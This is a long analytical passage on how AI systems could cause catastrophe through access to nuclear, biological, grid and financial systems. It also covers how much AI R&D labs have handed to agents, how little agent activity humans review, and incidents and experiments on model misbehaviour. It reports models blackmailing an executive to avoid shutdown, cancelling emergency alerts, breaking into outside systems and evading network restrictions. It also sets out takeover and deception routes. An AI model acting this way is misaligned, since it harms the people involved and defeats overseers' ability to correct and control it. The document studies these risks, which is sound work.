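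Vermeer says that a system missing any of these would fail. If he is right, each requirement is a bottleneck for extinction, and the one about physical systems makes access a bottleneck.

Most of the requirements on the list do not apply to a smaller catastrophe. A faulty warning could start a nuclear war that killed a billion people, even if nobody wanted extinction. The AI system would not have to outlive its maintainers either, because it would have done the damage before they were gone. It would still need either access to a dangerous physical system or influence over someone who has that access. For example, a false report could lead an official to order a launch.

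### Three routes to nuclear use

The RAND report distinguishes three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government might deliberately put AI models into the chain of decisions, an AI system might deceive people who have launch authority, or it might take control of nuclear systems without permission. The Sociable's commentary treats these alternatives as steps that must all succeed, as if people would have to give an AI system decision-making power and access and also fall for its deceptions. That reading makes nuclear use look much less likely.

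The report associates deliberate integration with the near future. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* gives reasons to doubt that states will let a model decide on a launch. An enemy could manipulate the data the model receives, and developers have no data from nuclear wars to train it on. Governments have also committed to keeping people in control of these weapons. Yet the Federation of American Scientists (2025), a think tank, reported after a workshop with 30 specialists that the US government had no guidance to manage or limit AI in nuclear command and control. The American system was not ready to adopt AI rapidly, which limits the risk for now but will no longer do so once engineers modernize the system.

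A rule against letting AI order a launch would also cover only the end of a long process. In the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan describes nuclear use as the intended result of a process with many interdependent systems. Leaders may have days or weeks to decide, or only minutes if they plan to launch on warning of an attack. A model that sorts satellite images for them affects what they believe when they decide, even though it has no access to a missile.

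An AI system could exploit this dependence through deception. The RAND report distinguishes "soft" disinformation, such as messages that persuade leaders a strike is necessary, from "hard" disinformation, such as manipulated technical data or signals. To feed officials false signals, an AI system would need access to a data source they trust, while for soft disinformation it might need only people who will read or hear its messages.

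People can resist false signals, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he ignored a false report from early-warning satellites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) cites his case and warns that AI could make such resistance harder by producing outputs that look authoritative but are difficult to trace, and by leaving less time to check them. It also describes how an AI system could provoke nuclear escalation without access to nuclear systems. If the system selects targets in a conventional war, it might pick a command center that also serves the enemy's nuclear forces, and the enemy might mistake the strike for an attempt to disarm it.

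For unauthorized control, the RAND team imagined a future in which nuclear safeguards are weak and AI is part of the chain of decisions. They expected a system to act through software connections because it cannot act physically. Whether this route works therefore depends heavily on how the launch process is engineered. If a person must physically complete one step, a system with only a network connection would have to deceive that person into doing it.

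According to the Existential Risk Observatory, the RAND researchers judged deception and unauthorized control to be serious risks. The Observatory's account does not list deliberate integration among them. The researchers held that neither deception nor unauthorized control threatened extinction, because "a single nuclear winter is unlikely to be an extinction risk". Both would still count as catastrophes under the standard used for questions of access, which includes any harm on the scale of bounded loss of control.

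### Who can refuse access

The hazards differ in how many people stand between an AI system and the harm, and in how many of them have to fail. Suppose that each of $n$ gatekeepers wrongly gives access with probability $q$ in a year, independently of the others. If one failure is enough for disaster, the chance is

$$P_{\text{any}} = 1 - (1-q)^n,$$

but if all of them have to fail, it is

$$P_{\text{all}} = q^n.$$

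A large number of gatekeepers can provide very weak or very strong protection, depending on whether one failure is enough to let the disaster happen or all of them must fail. Suppose $q$, the chance that a given gatekeeper fails, is one in a thousand (an invented value). If one failure is enough, the chance of disaster is about 0.3 percent with three gatekeepers and 63 percent with a thousand. If ten gatekeepers must all fail, the chance is $10^{-30}$, which is effectively zero.

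Nuclear launch systems have few gatekeepers, all of them in nine countries, and governments can screen and watch them closely. Biological laboratories are far more numerous, and a single bad one might be enough to start an outbreak. Making hundreds of megatons of a gas would take a whole industry. Many managers, suppliers and inspectors would have to cooperate or notice nothing, so the RAND team thought that an AI system would have to hide its intent, its actions and their effects. The estimated chance of $10^{-30}$ is still far too low, because the failures would not be independent. If a false account that satisfied the first manager always satisfied the others too, the chance would be one in a thousand.

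The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* describes how AI changes these barriers. It draws on workshops that more than 300 people attended, including a roundtable that the Federation covers in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, funded the project. In biology, the Federation expects AI to make information easier to get, but laboratory skill, practical know-how and materials to remain significant obstacles. Similarly, it argues that AI can supply knowledge and help plan radiological attacks, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so the material itself becomes the main constraint. If this is correct, physical access becomes more important as models improve, because it is the barrier they lower least.

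A capable model might gain access to computer networks by itself. The Federation of American Scientists considers cyberattacks on power, finance, transport and health care perhaps the most immediate route to a worst case. It compares them to NotPetya, malicious software that had no intelligence but spread automatically from network to network and caused damage estimated at more than $10 billion. That is about seven times the $1.4 billion that Stix and colleagues use as the lower limit for bounded loss of control. Thousands of companies each controlled their own computers, but an intruder can use the same software flaws to get into many companies' systems at once. Theft of a model would pose a further problem, and the Federation of American Scientists (2026) commissioned a paper on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for its roundtable on AI and cyber risk.

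An AI can cause some harm without access to a protected system. Propaganda needs readers and somewhere to publish, and both are easy to find. The Federation expects the worst effects of propaganda to come from a slow loss of trust, or from false claims that spread during a military crisis. Access limits do little to stop it, since a model blocked from one website can use another, or a person can post its text.

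| Hazard | Who can refuse access | How tightly access binds |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | A small number of officials in nine countries | Tightly at the launch system, loosely in the data and advice the officials rely on |
| Engineered pathogen | Many laboratories and suppliers, where one failure might be enough | Moderately, and less as laboratories multiply |
| Mass release of warming gases | Many chemical plants, a large share of which would have to fail | Tightly, unless one deception works on most of them |
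| Attack on grids or banks | Many operators, who often share software | Tightly against a weak intruder, loosely against a skilled one |
| Mass manipulation | Almost nobody | Hardly at all |

The ratings in the last column are judgments based on these conditions, and neither RAND nor the Federation ranks the hazards this way. The ratings assume that the AI system starts without authorized access. But the Federation compares a widely connected AI system to an insider threat, meaning a trusted employee who misuses credentials and knowledge of the organization. For example, a laboratory's visitor checks may not cover an AI assistant that already orders its supplies.

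This complicates the formula the Federation uses to organize its work, which defines risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Connecting an AI system to a laboratory creates a vulnerability, and it may also create the threat if the system has harmful aims. An owner who treats threat and vulnerability as separate will underestimate the effect. If the connection doubled both, the risk would be four times as large, though the Federation warns against reading the formula as a literal equation.

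### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

The Existential Risk Observatory rejects RAND's sceptical conclusion in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It argues that an AI system would not have to kill everyone directly, because it could take control first. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. The paper argues that once an AI system was in control, it could cause extinction by any method and at any pace, and nobody could stop it.

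This is a good objection to measuring danger by the number of people a weapon can kill. It also undermines the requirement that the system survive without maintainers, since a ruler could keep the maintainers alive until it had replaced them. But Rotterdam is a poor guide to how much access a takeover requires. Germany had already invaded with an army, and the Dutch knew who was attacking them and had every reason to expect attacks on more cities. A few deaths were enough because the attacker could clearly cause many more. To get the same result, an AI system would need control of comparable force, or of something it could credibly threaten to shut down, such as a power grid.

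The Observatory also suggests that an AI system could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people for whatever tasks it needs. This matters mainly for the pathogen case, which RAND thought would require generally capable robots to be common. RAND also grants that various human actors might plausibly carry out such an attack in future, so it is hard to see why robots would be indispensable. Paying people is one way to meet RAND's requirement of persuading them. It would easily secure a driver or a programmer, but it is much less certain to work on a launch officer, who has been screened, works with others and would know what the request meant.

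The remaining objection is that an advanced AI system would not be limited to three hazards. This is logically correct, because examining three scenarios cannot prove that no dangerous scenario exists, especially if the adversary may be cleverer than the analysts. On LessWrong, the forum where the reply appeared, readers answered that the Observatory should then have described a scenario of its own, and one complained that it had unfairly shifted the argument from extinction to loss of control. The Observatory responded that a ruler could order part of a population to kill the rest, as has happened in genocides, but this does not explain how an AI system would become a ruler.

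The reply shows that RAND's results are weak grounds for reassurance, but not that access is unimportant. A takeover by threat, payment or propaganda would still require access to armies, banks and broadcasters. The people who control them can refuse it, though they may have less practice at refusing than the people who guard missiles.

### Robots as a channel to the physical world

In *Converging Risks*, the Federation argues that a powerful rogue AI could work through the computers, money and people already connected to networks, so it would not need to build "robot armies". Robots could still make it much less dependent on people. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) considers a future with millions of mobile robots and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI able to perform any intellectual task a human can. It warns that such robots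 might be "one software update or hack away" from serving an attacker.

The attacker might be a criminal, a hostile state or an AI system whose goals conflict with those of its owners. The paper's scale of harm runs from stalking one person to something like open warfare. In its main example, hijacked robots and vehicles attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, putting about a million people at risk and disrupting a third of American container shipping. RAND has also run exercises on a scenario of this kind, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues call a "Robot Insurgency" in *Infinite Potential*.

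Capable robots would make three of the four requirements for extinction easier to meet. They would give an AI system control over physical things, reduce its need to persuade people, and perhaps maintain its hardware. They would also change who can refuse access. If a million household robots all run the same software, an attacker who compromises the manufacturer's updates has to get past only one company instead of a million owners.

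Vermeer and colleagues propose limits on the machines themselves. The principle of least functionality extends the idea behind least privilege to hardware and software features, so a robot gets only the parts its job requires. For example, a hijacked vacuum cleaner can do little because it has no hands. A robot without the computing power to run a large model is also less useful to an attacker who wants it to act independently. Other proposals would allow software updates only over a cable at authorized stations, and wireless commands only from authorized controllers. The physical limits are more dependable because they hold no matter who controls the software.

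Such limits also cost money, because the robots that could do the most damage are also the most productive. Vermeer and colleagues therefore want restrictions to depend on the setting, so that a cleaning robot would usually be acceptable in a home but banned from a military command center. They find that few, if any, broad restrictions would leave a country's competitiveness unharmed, and they expect inspectors to struggle with so many machines. They favor acting early because designs and standards are still easy to change. Their argument would be weaker if general-purpose robots stayed rare, or if manufacturers used such different systems that no single flaw affected many robots.

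### Possible paths and likely ones

One believable scenario is enough to show that a path to disaster exists. RAND's climate case shows that a path to human extinction is chemically possible, but not that AI could carry out its part. Failing to find a path is much weaker evidence that none exists, because it depends on how thoroughly the analysts searched. RAND's hypothesis was also hard to refute, since a scenario had to be "conclusively" a threat to count against it.

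Neither result gives a probability. Vermeer's team distrusted forecasts of extinction, which often put the chance between 0 and 10 percent by 2100. The Federation uses its worst cases as stress tests to find where institutions are least prepared, and takes no position on whether those cases are distractions, rare dangers or the default outcome.

A list of requirements can nonetheless put a ceiling on the risk. If extinction by a given set of means needs all four of RAND's conditions, with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_4$, then

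$$P(\text{extinction}) \le \min(p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4).$$

This holds even if the conditions are closely related. If an AI system had a 1 percent chance of ever controlling the necessary physical systems, the risk of catastrophe by those means could not exceed 1 percent, however persuasive or hostile the system was. This limit depends on the claim that the condition is necessary, which the Observatory disputes. It also requires an estimate of how likely access is. To get one, analysts would have to find out how often owners connect AI to dangerous systems and how often models get into them without authorization, rather than imagine disasters.

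## Records of how much authority has been delegated

Knowing what access owners have already given AI systems helps estimate how often they will give them dangerous access. The most detailed public figures come from AI companies, which measure how much of their own research their models do. These figures bear directly on the risk of catastrophe because a model that can influence the training of frontier models can shape later models.

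If a company announces that AI does a quarter of its work, the AI might only advise, it might act under the supervision of a person who can step in, or its decisions might be final, meaning nobody can overrule them before their effects are hard to undo. Most published figures measure how much work was done and don't show who had final authority.

### Writing code and running experiments

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from Apollo Research, uses "handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of AI research and development to AI agents inside the companies. The report divides handoff into doing the work, reviewing the work, and making decisions. Decisions include setting the direction of research and authorizing steps whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse, such as releasing a model. Handoff would be complete if agents developed their own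 successors and no person directed, reviewed or authorized anything. The counts underlying the report come almost entirely from the companies.

Agents have taken over much more of the work than of the decisions. As of May 2026, Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic, their developer, merged into its codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025. Pistillo and colleagues put the share above 90 percent by November 2026, citing Anthropic's announcement of a new model. Anthropic produced the 80 and 90 percent figures itself, and it cautions that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Engineers still direct and review the code, though a second copy of Claude now checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged.

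Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a broader measure. It uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where no person does. On this scale, Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" is level AL4, at which the model completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, and found no area of work at AL5.

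The 26 percent therefore measures work by models acting under supervision. The verb "drives" in the title of Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, suggests more independence than the scale does. Anthropic also reports that over 90 percent of the work is at AL3 or above, where AI at least "collaborates". That figure includes tasks in which people make the decisions and put the pieces together, so it differs from the share of code, though the two are easy to confuse.

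An average can also hide the most important cases. Suppose that people lead most research at a company, but agents lead every task in one project on training efficiency. Agents would propose changes, test them and pass the results to other agents, but the company-wide average would stay low. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report the level for each type of task and to flag any line of research that AI leads throughout.

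OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents finish research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them, and 25 percent for writing the code that serves trained models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate.

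Success rates are a sign of where delegation will probably spread next, since managers have little reason to delegate work that agents usually fail to finish. They don't measure what agents may already do without approval. A company could let agents launch training runs on their own despite a 35 percent success rate, or require approval even at 99 percent.

### How much people review

Agents already produce more than people can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half the work week to read everything their agents wrote. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) gives OpenAI's ratio as 3.1 days of agent work per day of human work. The ratio rose to 5.7 in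 the company's November figures.

The companies have responded by using models to check other models. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its most-used internal platform, where an automated monitor screens every action before it runs. That month the monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. Another monitor reads the agents' transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

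Pistillo and colleagues use these numbers to estimate the share of activity that people review. Anthropic's second monitor flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the weekly total is between

$$\frac{100{,}000}{0.002} = 50 \text{ million} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{100{,}000}{0.001} = 100 \text{ million}.$$

Apollo estimates that fifty human reviews amount to between 0.00005 and 0.0001 percent of all transcripts, or at most one in a million. For OpenAI, it infers from the company's March 2026 account of its monitoring that 0.001 to 0.01 percent of coding sessions were escalated for review. Apollo's headline figure of "less than 0.01%" covers both companies. Apollo calculated these percentages itself, and they are not the companies' own measurements.

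These percentages leave out ordinary supervision, such as an engineer reading an agent's code before merging it. They include only cases that a monitor passed to a safety reviewer, so they are a poor measure of how much of the agents' work anyone sees. They are more useful for estimating how often a person examines an agent's behavior specifically for signs of misconduct.

Fifty human reviews a week might be plenty, even if they are a tiny share of the total, if the monitors caught every serious problem and ranked the flags well. Automated review can also catch problems that people miss. When Anthropic ran its code reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But a monitor may miss the same problems as the agents it monitors, especially if both are versions of the same model. Coverage is also incomplete.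 Anthropic's figures apply to one platform, and OpenAI reports monitoring "most" of the settings in which it deploys its frontier models.

A direct test would be to plant flaws in the agents' work and count how many get past the monitors and the human reviewers. American airports similarly project images of fictitious weapons onto the screens of staff checking real luggage. Apollo has tested both companies' automated monitors with planted failures. Pistillo and colleagues know of no comparable published test of the human reviewers, who are the last defense when a monitor fails.

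Reviewers also need time to act on what a monitor flags. In one incident in September 2026, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the run. During such a delay, a supposedly supervised agent has close to final authority, because whatever it does takes effect. A burst of alarms would lengthen the delay. A team that reviews 50 cases a week would need almost two years to go through 5,000 flags, although it could presumably work faster in an emergency.

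### Who makes the decisions

In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues write that AI companies are increasingly handing off decisions about safety and deployment. In the body of the report, however, they call decision-making the least advanced part of handoff and say that people, including chief executives, chief scientists and members of safety committees, still make the consequential choices to go ahead or stop. The body is more convincing because the summary's claim that high-level decisions are being transferred is based on the 26 percent figure, and at that level a person still supervises and approves the outputs. Help Net Security likewise reports that people at OpenAI set priorities and decide whether to develop or deploy a system.

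Control over the direction of research is less secure. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

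OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited all of them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, some of their colleagues described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said that his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. This evidence comes from interviews and depends on memory, but it suggests a gradual shift in influence that a list of permissions would not show.

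A person may also approve a decision without really making it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a 2026 Anthropic study that Pistillo and colleagues cite, each participant worked with an AI agent secretly instructed to favor one option. Participants chose that option 86 percent of the time. Pistillo and colleagues do not say how often people would have chosen it anyway, so the size of the agents' influence is uncertain. If there were two equally attractive options, people would be expected to choose it 50 percent of the time without the agents' influence, and the effect would be large. An official record of such a choice would show that a human made the decision and an AI gave advice.

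Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to hand off the remaining decisions as well, because people slow everything else down. They cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If people keep a share $h$ of the original working time and agents do the rest $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{h + \frac{1-h}{s}}.$$

Suppose a project takes 100 days, one of which people spend deciding whether to release the model. If agents do the other 99 days of work ten times as fast, the whole project runs 9.2 times as fast. Letting agents make the release decision too would raise this only to 10, so a company would gain little by giving up its final say. But if agents work a hundred times as fast, the project runs about 50 times as fast when people make the decision and 100 times as fast when agents do. The pressure to delegate the last few decisions is therefore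 weak at first and grows as the rest of the work gets faster.

The formula leaves out the consequences of a bad decision, which might persuade a company to spend the extra day. It also treats the time a human decision takes as fixed, though a company could shorten it by preparing the evidence earlier or having more people work on it. Much depends on which decisions a company promises to reserve for humans. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it was considering requiring human approval of "certain decisions", but it had not said which ones.

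Outsiders can check little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, did the closest thing to an audit, spending about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It also found that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish, and the assessment covered speed, so it neither confirms nor refutes the figures on who decides.

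### Nuclear command and other military uses

The public record on nuclear weapons consists mainly of promises. After meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement has no provision for inspection, and it covers only the decision itself, not the data and advice leaders rely on to make it. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in 2022 to keep people involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Taken seriously, the word "informing" would extend that commitment to warning systems.

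The false alarm of 26 September 1983 shows why the distinction matters. Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command center that received data from early-warning satellites. The system reported one American missile launch, then four more, but it could not launch anything in response. Petrov's job was to judge the warning and report to his superiors, and he told them it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve many more than five missiles, and he knew the system was new and imperfect. The usual explanation is that the satellites registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket flames.

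The satellite system was authorized only to warn, which gave Petrov time to use what he knew. If the warning had triggered a launch automatically, his doubts would have made no difference. But the safeguard depended heavily on him. A more trusting officer might have passed the warning on, leaving the leadership a few minutes to decide. An officer whose system had been right for ten years would have had less reason to doubt it, so better warning systems could weaken the human check on their rare mistakes.

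Armed forces already let some conventional weapons fire automatically. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships from missiles, can detect, track and shoot at a target without a further order once the crew puts it in automatic mode. A person approving each shot would often be too late. US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Phalanx shows that commanders will give up the final decision when speed matters enough. It's weak evidence that they would trust a general-purpose model with a campaign, because it works by narrow rules and guards a small area.

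Neither the nuclear promises nor the directive includes a count of the systems in use, and a policy about human judgment doesn't show how much time people have to exercise it. The Federation of American Scientists recommends independent review, audit logs and stricter approval for riskier uses, including military decision support and systems close to nuclear command. Of these measures, audit logs would help most in measuring how much authority has been delegated. If the logs recorded how long officers took to decide and how often they rejected a model's advice, investigators could tell whether the officers were still making the decisions.

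### Power, water and finance

Electricity networks delegated authority to machines long before language models existed. Protective relays disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second, and automatic controls adjust the output of power stations every few seconds without asking an engineer. Water companies let controllers switch pumps on and off as tanks empty and fill. These devices follow fixed rules that an engineer can test in advance. A count of the operators that let a general-purpose model send such commands would be more informative, but neither industry has a well-known counterpart to the AI companies' figures. The official guidance on AI in operational technology describes how owners can connect models safely but does not include a survey of how many have done so.

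*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that in February 2026, 65 percent of agents' tools across the whole economy could take actions such as editing files, running code or making financial transactions, up from 27 percent in November 2024. This suggests a shift from advice to action, but the measure counts a tool that renames a file the same as one that moves money. It also doesn't show whether the user must approve each use.

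Anthropic's study of millions of interactions with its coding agent supports the same conclusion. A short summary of the study, *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (ypyl, 2026), reports that the length of time the agent worked on its own nearly doubled in three months. Most of its actions carried little risk, but some were in sensitive fields such as health care and finance. Experienced users gave the agent more autonomy but also monitored it actively.

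A bank can give the same AI agent very different amounts of authority. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank that uses agents to check new clients' identities, collect their credit histories and flag possible rule violations. The agents only advise if an employee reads each flag and decides what to do, but they act on their own if a flag automatically blocks the account. If the client has no way to appeal, the agents' decision is final. A count of banks that "use AI agents" would not distinguish between these cases.

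Trading firms have let programs make decisions at high speed for decades, and the failure of Knight Capital, a large American broker, in 2012 shows what can happen when nobody can stop them in time. According to an October 2013 order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, Knight had updated the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician installed the new code on only seven of Knight's eight servers. The eighth still had an old, disused function, which the new orders activated by mistake. This function no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders.

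When the market opened on 1 August, the program had 212 small customer orders to fill. Over about 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with billions of dollars of shares it did not want and lost more than $460 million. Before trading began, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but these were not designed as alarms and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the fault to them.

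The program had no real intelligence, and nobody had broken in. Knight had given it the authority to trade on the firm's account with no effective cap on the total and no quick way to cut it off. Staff were present throughout and were authorized to stop it, but this helped little while they didn't know what was wrong. The loss was about a third of the $1.4 billion that Stix and colleagues use as the lower limit for bounded loss of control. Knight's response was faster than OpenAI's two and a half hours in September 2026, although the two emergencies were very different.

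A cap on the firm's total position would have limited the loss even if no one understood the fault. SEC rules already required brokers to have such controls, and the commission fined Knight $12 million for violating the rules. Another trading firm acquired Knight within a year. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that careless companies suffer the consequences of failures that outsiders can trace. The case also shows that a firm may omit an inexpensive safeguard even when the law requires it and the firm's survival is at stake.

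### Access that companies took back

People who argue that humans will hand over access willingly usually also claim that it will be very hard to take back. The claim got a partial test in August and September 2026, when AI companies withdrew some of their own models' access after a series of break-ins by AI agents.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had responded with a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The pause covered training that prepared its latest models for release, and OpenAI used the time to strengthen security, testing and monitoring. Its September post *Path to Astra* adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

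Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured security tests. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity evaluations. It is less clear whether the halt to evaluations was also temporary.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to this incident, and the Associated Press to earlier ones in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street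 Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

The end of that pause is harder to date. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November. The company's median researcher used 62 percent more agent computing in October than in September, measured at list prices. OpenAI had therefore either lifted much of the pause by then or never applied it to the models that most researchers used. Neither fact shows when OpenAI restored the most capable models' tools, or whether it restored all of them.

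These cases show that owners sometimes take access back. Two companies competing fiercely did so within weeks of serious incidents, and at least one gave up a planned release. But the pauses whose length is known lasted only weeks, and the companies restored access to their own systems when they judged it safe. OpenAI's researchers also valued their agents highly. To keep them for three months, the median researcher would have given up 30 percent of the team's computing power or, in answer to a separate question, 40 percent of its staff.

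Stopping a training run is also easier than removing a system that other people depend on, like the hospital AI in the MIRI essay. By the time a hospital wanted to switch such a system off, it might no longer employ anyone who knew the old procedures. An owner who wants the option to withdraw access later must therefore keep paying for a second way of doing the work, even when nothing is going wrong.

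## Experiments on what models do with access and whether they can gain more

An owner deciding how much access to give a model needs to know whether the model would misuse that access and whether it could get more without permission. Records of delegation seldom show either. Researchers test both in simulations, where the model's emails, military orders and break-ins are meant to have no real effects.

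### Blackmail in an invented company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers by giving them jobs at invented companies. In the best-known scenario, the model handled a company's email and could read and send messages without approval. The emails it read showed that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times per model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the executive's affair in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 percent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

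In a more extreme scenario, an accident trapped the executive in a server room with little oxygen, and the model had the authority to cancel automatic emergency alerts. Most of the models cancelled the alerts at least some of the time.

The model carried out the blackmail using only the access it had been given. An email assistant has to read and send email, so the owner could not have prevented the blackmail by removing unnecessary permissions. Stix and colleagues suggest requiring a person to approve each message from their email assistant. The same requirement would have prevented the blackmail if the person read the messages.

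*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints passages in which Anthropic attributed the harmful behavior to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion. Anthropic also wrote that it knew of no case of such behavior in real use. The scenarios were highly artificial. Anthropic put a damaging secret in the inbox, gave the model a reason to use it, and left it few other ways to achieve its goal. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model used blackmail.

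The 96 percent is therefore the chance of blackmail in a very unusual situation, and an owner also needs to know how often that situation arises. Anthropic's experiment doesn't estimate that frequency. If one email assistant in 100,000 faced the situation each year (an invented number), a million assistants would produce about ten cases of blackmail a year.

### Models in command of states

War games test what models do with much more authority. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models play the governments of eight invented nations. All five tended to escalate conflicts, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. These models are long out of date.

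In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

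| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 7 percent is one case and 14 percent is two. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 never chose it. In both of its cases, a random accident built into the simulation replaced a less violent action with all-out war. In one, the model had ordered nuclear strikes it described as strictly limited to military targets in the disputed area. A government that gave a model this authority would have to worry about malfunctions as well as bad judgment, and if the model often chose actions near the top of the scale, a small malfunction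 or misjudgment could be enough to start all-out war.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A defense ministry that tested it only without deadlines would have concluded that it was cautious. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

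Payne gave the models eight conciliatory options, from a minor concession to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action they chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of choices.

These percentages are weaker evidence about real crises than they appear. Payne assigned the models the roles of rival leaders, one of them tolerant of risk, in a contest with a winner and a loser. People playing strategy games also launch missiles they would never launch in real life. No human teams played the same games, so the study can't show that the models were more aggressive than people would have been. However, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), whom Payne cites, found older models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

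The games also give models complete command, which no government is known to have done. A state is more likely to use a model as an adviser. A model reluctant to recommend concessions would be a problem even if a person made every decision, because leaders might not hear about options that could end the crisis.

### Starting sabotage and continuing it

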